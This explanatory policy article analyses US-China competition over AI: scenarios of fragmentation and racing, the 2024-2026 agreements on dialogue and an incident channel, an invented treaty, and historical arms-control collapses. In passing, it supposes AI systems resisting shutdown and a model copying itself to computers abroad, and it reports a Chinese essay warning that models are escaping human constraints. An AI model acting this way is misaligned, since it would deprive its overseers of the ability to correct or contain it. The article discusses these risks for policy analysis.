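# Great-power rivalry over AI in the 2030s, and what follows if an agreement fails

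## What do fragmentation, an unconstrained race and a stable balance mean?

Great-power rivalry over AI is the competition among the strongest states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable AI and gain power and wealth from it. The two governments also want to avoid accidents and war. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents, neither of which limits what either country may build. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

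Three terms describe what could happen if the major powers never reach a binding agreement, or reach one that later fails. In *fragmentation*, the powers have separate AI rules, standards and supply chains, and no common rules bind them. In an *unconstrained race*, rivals develop AI as fast as they can, and no agreement, law or threat slows them. In a *stable balance*, no rival gains by abandoning restraint, so restraint lasts even without trust. These conditions can overlap, because a fragmented world can develop AI quickly or slowly and can be stable or unstable in either case.

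### The technology

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems (those that handle many kinds of task) at a given time. The level of capability needed to qualify changes every year.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions differ in strictness. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, requires human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only most tasks, but at the level of the most competent humans. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay by Mitre and Predd from the American research organisation RAND, calls the threshold "potentially unknowable". The parties to a treaty that took effect "when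 AGI arrives" would therefore first disagree about whether it had arrived.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Some researchers expect it soon after AGI, because AI systems would by then be improving AI systems, and each generation would speed up the development of the next (an "intelligence explosion"). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as in the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that Trump wants "super intelligence", or "SI", to replace "AI" in all US documents, because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

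*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips perform. Compute interests diplomats because inspectors can find and count chips, whereas AI itself, as Rendall and colleagues write, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". *Verification*, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, depends heavily on being able to find and count chips.

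*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. It could happen suddenly, if a very capable system resisted being switched off, or gradually, as people handed over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back.

### Why states expect power from AI

The economic hope is that AI will speed up invention. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A country that alone had such growth for even a few years would pull far ahead.

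The military hope, or fear, is that superintelligence might remove a rival's ability to strike back with nuclear weapons, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by creating an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Other sceptics expect rivals to close any lead through spying, or point out that a brilliant design still has to be procured and manufactured.

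Politicians have mostly sided with the believers. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris AI summit that authoritarian regimes would use AI to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance.

How true that slogan is depends on the *winner's advantage*, which is how much more the first state to build superintelligence gains than the second. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that leaders will disagree about its size. Some will see AI as a winner-take-all contest in which coming second means subordination. Others will see an ordinary technological race, worth running for commercial and strategic reasons but no more in need of special diplomacy than earlier ones. The size of the advantage may become clear only when it is too late to act on it.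 The game-theory paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes that a smaller winner's advantage gives states more selfish reason to accept a halt. The winner's advantage differs from the *capability gap*, which is how far the leading state is ahead of its rival at a given moment. A six-month gap could be trivial or decisive, depending on what the winner can do with it.

### The security dilemma

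States may end up competing even when none of them wants to attack. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), uses the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain lived by trade and needed a fleet strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open. But such a fleet could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. Germany built a large navy of its own. The British thought it could only be meant for use against them, because a superior German fleet would let the German army invade Britain, while no British naval victory would bring British forces any closer to Berlin. Jervis judged the British half right. The German fleet was directed against Britain, but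 the British overlooked what every German planner knew, that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could threaten Germany's colonies and trade.

States can rarely strengthen their defences without alarming their rivals. AI makes this even harder because a data centre that designs medicines can also look for weaknesses in a rival's power grid, and observers outside the building cannot tell which it is doing.

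Talk of a race can worsen the dilemma, just as hardware can. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and firms associated with the United States have built up almost all of the story of such a race. But they add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

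Scholars disagree about how severe the security dilemma is. Jervis thought that its severity varies, and that rivals can cooperate when being cheated would not ruin them. On this view, a lasting limit on AI depends on getting the conditions right. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security, which would make a lasting limit a rare exception.

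### Rules and speed

Fragmentation concerns whether the major powers share rules for AI, and a race concerns how fast they develop it. Combining rules and speed gives four possible situations, each with its own visible signs. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations study by Brandt and Segal, uses a similar framework. One of its axes also runs from common, enforced rules to a separate framework for each major country, but the other is how many actors can build frontier AI.

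| | The major powers share rules | Each bloc has its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | Governments agree limits on training. Foreign inspectors visit data centres, and more capable systems arrive late or not at all. | Supply chains and laws are separate, but few new frontier systems appear. Each government holds back its own developers, or lacks the chips or electricity to go faster. |
| **Speed** | Developers in both countries run the same safety tests and report accidents in the same form. Spending on chips keeps climbing and new systems come out every few months. | American and Chinese chips, models and standards do not work together. Governments ban exports, pour in money, hide results and cut testing short. |

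Civil aviation has had shared rules without restraint for eighty years, and its common safety rules helped airlines to grow. Slow-moving blocs are harder to picture, but fear could produce them. In "The Corked Bottle", one of eight scenarios in a RAND report summarized in a repost by geopolitic.ro (2025), the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction. This would lead to slow-moving blocs if each government acted under its own law and allowed no outside inspection, or to shared restraint if governments acted by treaty. RAND's "Cold War 2", in which AGI development spreads and strengthens America's rivals, especially China, comes closer to blocs that race.

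Both axes are matters of degree. A patchwork of overlapping institutions counts as fragmentation here when none of its rules binds both the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected AI to be governed by a patchwork of bodies, as climate change is. It regarded some division as inevitable because the powers had approached the internet so differently. The United States left it largely to the market, the European Union put rights first, and China put the state in charge. The paper's concern was that dissatisfied governments would go "forum shopping", choosing whichever body suited them or founding a rival one.

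The line between a fast race and an unconstrained one is not always clear. By the strict definition, the United States and China are not in an unconstrained race now. As evidence, Rendall and colleagues cite the lack of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Washington's repeated loosening of its limits on chip sales to China. The chip sales are good evidence, since a government determined to win above all else would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips it needs to compete. The lack of secrecy is weaker evidence, because private companies do most of the work and can move very fast while selling their models to the public.

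A *race to the bottom* is a related but narrower kind of race, in which competitors cut safety precautions, standards or oversight to gain an advantage. It often accompanies a race for capability, because careless development is quicker, but it can also happen without one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that countries will weaken their rules simply to attract AI investment.

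### What makes any of these stable

Each of the four combinations may or may not be a stable balance, depending on what a state would gain by changing course. Jervis described the best case as one in which a state will not suffer greatly if others cheat, but will lose a great deal in the long run if cooperation breaks down. States then have no need to cheat out of fear and nothing to gain from wrecking the arrangement.

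The American argument over the hydrogen bomb around 1950 was mainly about the first half of that condition. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time. Supporters held that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who disagree about the winner's advantage in AI are having much the same argument.

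The danger for an AI agreement is *breakout*, which means leaving or cheating to get ahead before others can respond. Shared restraint is stable if breakout is slow enough, or detected early enough, for the other side to catch up, and unstable if a few months of hidden training would give one side a decisive lead. Threats may preserve restraint when inspections fail. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) is the idea that states deter each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it.

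Blocs can race each other and still be in balance if they hold back from something other than speed, such as attacking each other. The United States and the Soviet Union added warheads for decades while neither stood to gain by attacking. Similarly, two AI powers might build as fast as they could and still leave each other's data centres alone. This balance would be stable but not safe, because it would do nothing to prevent loss of control over AI systems.

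### Three ways for an agreement to fail

Rival powers may never reach an agreement, either because talks fail over the terms or because the parties are enemies and never begin talking. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a prolonged conflict between the United States and China could rule out coordination even if leaders on both sides saw AI as a threat to human existence, because they would have to rebuild diplomatic channels while still hostile to each other.

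An agreement may also exist but be too weak to matter, which is the case if neither side develops AI differently because of it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks between the two countries to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, with no negotiated limits. That might well prevent accidents, but it would not slow a race. If the exchange broke down, it would be wrong to call this "the collapse of AI arms control", because the two countries would not have agreed to any limits.

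Strictly speaking, an agreement can collapse only if it was working. This can happen even between states that signed sincerely, and Jervis gave the basic reason, which is that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors. After a collapse, the rivals know more about each other's data centres than they would have without a treaty, and they have a new grievance. Each may also have chips that the treaty's limits kept it from fully using, which it can now use for a much larger training run.

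### An invented treaty

The following case is invented to make the later arguments concrete. In 2030 the United States and China sign a treaty that caps each training run at 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run either has completed. American systems are then about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. Each country declares every data centre with more than 20,000 AI chips and lets the other's inspectors in. Either may withdraw on 90 days' notice. The treaty does not limit the number of chips a country owns, the running of systems already trained, or research into more efficient training methods. No third country joins.

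In March 2032 Washington announces that its satellites have found a large undeclared data centre in western China. Beijing replies that the site only runs finished systems, and refuses an inspection until the United States explains a training run that an American company has allegedly split between two allied countries. Outsiders cannot tell whether either side has cheated. The United States gives notice, and the cap lapses in June. By then both countries own several times as many AI chips as they did in 2030.

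## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

The real agreements between the United States and China are much smaller than the invented treaty. By early December 2026 the two countries had agreed that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, that officials would meet to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and that each side would have a way to contact the other about AI incidents. An American cabinet member has also described an understanding about AI in military operations, but it does not appear in the official Chinese account of the same meeting.

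### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden, then the US president, met Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement responds to the worry that an AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons could start a war through a software fault before anyone noticed. The United States had already committed itself to human control in a 2022 review of its nuclear policy, so Biden gave nothing up, but China's commitment was new. The statement is narrow because it still allows an AI system to scan radar and satellite data for signs of an attack and warn a president that missiles are on their way. The president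 would then make the decision, as the statement requires, but with only a few minutes and little information beyond the warning.

The statement doesn't require either government to show the other how its command system works, and it may not need to. Handing the launch decision to a machine would give most states little advantage and create a serious risk of accident, so neither side has much reason to cheat. A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might be an exception, since it could want a system that retaliated automatically. The two countries may already be close to a stable balance on this one issue.

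### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI was a minor topic in Beijing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, observed in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's record of the talks explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

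The Washington summit produced the dialogue and the incident channel. Each government published its own text. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one, which the state news agency published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has AI in seventh place, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two passages on AI together, and they match closely:

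| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
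| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange, although the dialogue was new. They were probably counting Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on creating the channel during those talks.

The two sides differ most over what to call the technology. The White House said they had agreed on "super intelligence". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that Beijing "respects" the American choice of term and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The difference hardly matters for a discussion group, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty, where a limit on "super intelligence"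 might cover every AI product on the market or, as researchers use the term, nothing that exists yet.

The two governments have not said what either of them must report through the incident channel, so some commentators overrate it when they liken it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Suppose a Chinese company discovers that one of its models has copied itself to computers abroad. A warning would help American firms find the copies, but it would also show Washington how capable the model was and how badly its makers had guarded it. Beijing would have good reasons to wait until it was sure, and by then the warning might be useless. American officials would face the same temptation to wait after an accident at an American company.

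A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, the Pentagon said. The two militaries are now working on this problem separately. In the September text they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they had not yet done so. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That seems fair, because officials who already know each other have a better chance of sorting out a false alarm, whatever the channel's rules turn out to be.

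### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the summit in Shenzhen later that month would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This was more specific than anything in the September texts, but it would not require either country to show the other its test results or hold back a model that did badly.

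Trump and Xi met on 19 November, again during an APEC summit. They had about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump's opening remarks alone covered farm exports, the trade balance, Iran's nuclear programme and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. His words, as given in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave its scope uncertain. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. A rule for any military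 decision would cover a drone choosing one target, whereas a rule for major operations might apply only to the order that starts a campaign and leave thousands of later choices to machines.

"Involved" can be interpreted just as loosely. An officer who receives 300 machine-selected targets in an hour and approves them all, spending an average of 12 seconds on each, is involved in the decisions but can hardly be said to control them.

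The Chinese account does not confirm the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed. The two versions are compatible, since a general wish for human control would include control of weapons, and Xi had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. But both governments published nearly identical wording in September, whereas the November agreement rests on one American official's television interview. Until Beijing confirms it, it is weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the statement Biden obtained.

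It is also unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session between officials, delegations or a date for another round. The promise was so loose that the presidents' own conversation might satisfy it, although that conversation lasted only an hour and also had to cover tariffs and Taiwan.

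### Trump's opposition to AI rules

In Shenzhen, Trump told APEC leaders that he opposed regulating AI, but reporters recorded a key word differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* says he vowed to block any "globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), an Indian news agency's report based on notes from the White House press pool, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". The first wording rejects international rules, and the second also rejects strict rules at home. Either would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that limited training.

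Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. In September he had said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He seems willing to let the two countries warn and advise each other so long as nothing slows American companies down.

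The two leaders differ about international institutions, but in Shenzhen both argued for more AI, and neither asked APEC for a slowdown. Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged members to use AI to upgrade their industries and to let data flow more easily across borders. He also offered $20 million for APEC cooperation.

### How worried is Beijing?

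Some official Chinese writing expresses much more alarm than Xi's speech. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

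The Chinese Communist Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the editors are unlikely to have printed such a passage carelessly. But an essay there is not a government decision and does not commit China to stop anything. The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders talk about AI risk only to slow down the United States, because it would be odd to teach party members an argument meant to mislead foreigners. It is weaker evidence that China would accept limits. A government that takes loss of control seriously may negotiate, or it may decide to build the most capable systems itself and supervise them tightly.

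### Why wider agreement is stuck

Bessent said in the interview announcing the military agreement that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. If that lead is what keeps America safe, any limit that lets China catch up is a threat, even if both sides obey it.

China has the opposite problem, and its nuclear policy shows how it might respond. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Since his first term, Trump has wanted all three countries to reduce their arsenals. As Reuters noted, China has always refused, arguing that its arsenal is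 much smaller than the other two. It could make the same objection to a cap on AI that preserved an American lead. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making AI chips. Both states can want AI to be safe and still reject every limit the other would sign, because the leading state fears letting its rival catch up and the trailing state fears being kept behind.

Talks among many countries have to deal with the same US and Chinese positions, as well as those of other military powers. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each one. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat (2026), reported that experts have two years to write the text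 and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The Geneva decision is progress, since negotiators will now work on a text. But it covers what armies may do with AI, not how capable the AI may become, so a state could obey every rule on autonomous weapons and still race to build superintelligence. The timetable is also discouraging, because if rules for a fairly well-defined class of weapons take 15 years to draft, a general agreement on frontier AI that began the same way would not be ready until the 2040s.

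### What is missing

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development, so either country may train a model of any size, on as many chips as it can get, and release it at any time. American AI companies have begun to propose limits on AI capabilities, but neither government has adopted them.

The incident channel has no published threshold for alerts. A workable one might require a call within 24 hours if a model escaped its developer's control, or if an AI system attacked computers in the other country without orders. Without such a list, each side will decide for itself which incidents are serious enough to report. American officials who heard nothing after a suspicious cyberattack would not know whether their Chinese counterparts were hiding something, had not noticed the attack, or did not think it was worth reporting.

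The two countries have not agreed on any verification either. Neither government has the right to inspect the other's data centres, and neither has to declare how many chips it owns or which models it has tested. Even inspectors would struggle to check the pledges about human control, because whether a person makes the final decision depends on procedures and software that armed forces keep secret, and a programmer could change the software within hours.

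Finally, nobody has set a penalty for ignoring the channel or skipping the dialogue. A government that did either would lose some goodwill, and the other could do the same in return. The three-way declaration has the same weakness, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

If the dialogue ended, AI development would continue at the same pace, but in a crisis American and Chinese officials would find it harder to tell whether an AI incident was an accident or an attack.

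### The Miami summit

Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December 2026, for the fourth time that year, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Trade is the most urgent issue, because the two sides have yet to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might choose something easy to show results and build trust. If he is right, in Miami they could set a date for the AI dialogue or agree on a list of contacts for the channel, but they are very unlikely to agree to limits on AI development.

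The AI talks also depend on the wider US-China relationship. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, and China has drafted its own export controls on AI technology. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the détente would be tested by the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington, where Trump's Republicans had just lost control of Congress. If the trade truce lapses, the AI dialogue could easily lapse too, since neither side would lose anything of value by cancelling a meeting.

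Trump and Xi have so far agreed to nothing about AI that binds their successors. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump's term ends in January 2029, so anything they arrange must outlast at least one change of American president to have any effect in the 2030s.

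## What happened when earlier agreements between rivals failed?

No agreement between Washington and Beijing limits AI, so there is no direct evidence of what happens when such a limit fails. The closest evidence comes from six cases involving agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, and telecommunications. These are too few to establish a rule, and in most of them the hostility that ended the agreement would have driven the rivals apart anyway. But they show how fast rivals can move once a limit ends, and what sometimes holds them back.

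### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 they fixed the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start one for ten years.

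The navies then competed in cruisers, a smaller kind of warship. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could own, so the powers built cruisers of the maximum size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed that gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines too.

Many Japanese naval officers found the ratio humiliating, and they gained influence in Tokyo after Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It demanded equality at another conference in London and walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused. The limits lapsed at the end of that year.

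Britain laid the keels of two battleships the next day. In November 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old maximum. Japan hid the ship's size. When the United States, Britain and France asked Japan in 1938 whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons, it refused to say, and they raised their own limit to 45,000. In July 1940, after the fall of France, the US Congress authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70%.

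Japan was bound to lose this race because American shipyards could build far more than Japanese ones. The ratio Japan resented had protected it by limiting the American fleet, which shows that a trailing state can be worse off without such a limit. Japanese planners came to expect that their strength relative to the American fleet would peak around the end of 1941 and then fall quickly, which was one reason they attacked when they did.

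The lapse of the treaties did not cause the war. Japan left them because it wanted to act freely in China and the western Pacific, and it would probably have come into conflict with the United States there even if the treaties had stayed in force. By November 1936 Japan had also signed a pact with Nazi Germany, so blocs were forming at the same time as the arms race.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, starting with the uranium mines, and would have wide powers of inspection. States that cheated would face penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

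The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing bombs within three months, and controls to follow. Baruch's order would have made the Soviet Union open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. The United States, in turn, would have given up its only great advantage under the Soviet proposal, with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. When the UN's atomic commission voted at the end of December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

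In August 1946 Congress stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 300 in 1950. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. As the world divided into blocs, the United States and its allies founded NATO in 1949 and soon afterwards set up CoCom, a committee to coordinate their bans on exporting strategic goods to communist countries.

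The nuclear arms race was probably under way before the Baruch Plan failed, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. When it failed, the United States and the Soviet Union lost a possible way out of that race. Failed talks on AI would probably have a similar effect, since American and Chinese developers are already competing.

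### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats in Geneva negotiated a permanent ban. The three governments signed nothing and gave each other no right to inspect. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

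On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out nearly 60 tests in about nine weeks. One of them, at about 50 megatons, was the largest human-made explosion ever. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force.

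The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks, but it was not ready to begin its main series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. The world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests that year, more than in any other. The Soviet Union gained a lead of several months because it had prepared in secret while the United States had made no such preparations, which is the danger known as breakout.

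The race in testing was short. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators in Moscow needed less than two weeks, because talks since 1958 had already covered the technical questions and because the treaty left out the hardest one, which was how to verify a ban on underground tests. These were difficult to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three visits a year and the United States wanted at least seven, so the treaty allowed underground tests. It reduced radioactive fallout but did not slow the arms race much, and both countries carried out more tests after signing it than before.

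### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons, but the convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove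 it, and the scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

Soviet cheating on the ban on biological weapons did not start an open arms race. President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and expected little military benefit from biological ones. Even when American officials suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, they saw no need to match its programme. The Soviet Union kept that programme going for almost twenty years after the United States had ended its own. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States was cheating too.

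### The Dubai telecommunications treaty, 2012

In December 2012, delegates met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. Russia, China and many Arab and African governments wanted to give states and the UN's telecommunications agency a larger role in overseeing the internet. The United States and its allies feared that this would legitimize censorship. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new text, 89 signed. The 55 that did not included the United States, Britain, Japan and most of the European Union.

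From 2015 the signatories had new rules while the other countries kept the old ones. Calls and data kept crossing borders much as before, because private companies own most of the cables and have contracts with each other, and engineers in other organisations set the technical standards. Neither camp had any reason to hurry, since a different Russian rule on spam, for example, doesn't make the United States less safe.

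The vote on the Dubai treaty mostly reflected an existing split over who should govern the internet, and that split has since widened. China passed a strict cybersecurity law in 2016, and in 2019 Russia passed a law intended to let it run its part of the internet separately. Neither country needed the treaty to pass these laws.

### New START, 2010 to 2026

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Each could have no more than 800 launchers, including empty ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that this cap was meant to stop either country from keeping spare launchers and quickly filling them.

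Verification of New START failed first. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation because of American support for Ukraine, and the two countries stopped exchanging data. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) cites a US State Department finding that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during parts of 2024 but had not gone far above it. The limits therefore roughly held for three years with almost no cooperation on verification, though a few extra warheads would have made little difference to either side.

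In September 2025 Russia offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but in January he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, and Trump wrote that day that he wanted "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

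There is a serious case for his decision. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, argued that without inspections Russia could cheat at little risk while the United States complied. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* reported that China's intercontinental missile force had grown by 88% while the American one had shrunk by 11%. It also reported that Russia's submarine-launched missiles had increased by more than 20%, but this is not evidence of cheating, since the treaty capped totals and let each side choose its own mix. The argument about China is stronger, because a limit on two countries becomes harder to defend as a third catches up.

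Neither side appears to have built up its deployed forces much since February. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The United States made no such promise. In TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, the US Air Force said it could put several warheads on each of its land-based missiles but would not comment on what it was actually doing.

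On 3 March the Air Force tested one of those missiles with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads down to their targets. Planners had scheduled the launch years earlier, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *GT 255* (2026), although it looked like a signal because it came a month after the treaty ended. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* noted similar tests with three vehicles in 2023 and 2024. On 12 May Russia announced a successful test of its Sarmat missile, which it had originally planned to bring into service in 2018. Both tests would probably have taken place even if the treaty had still been in force.

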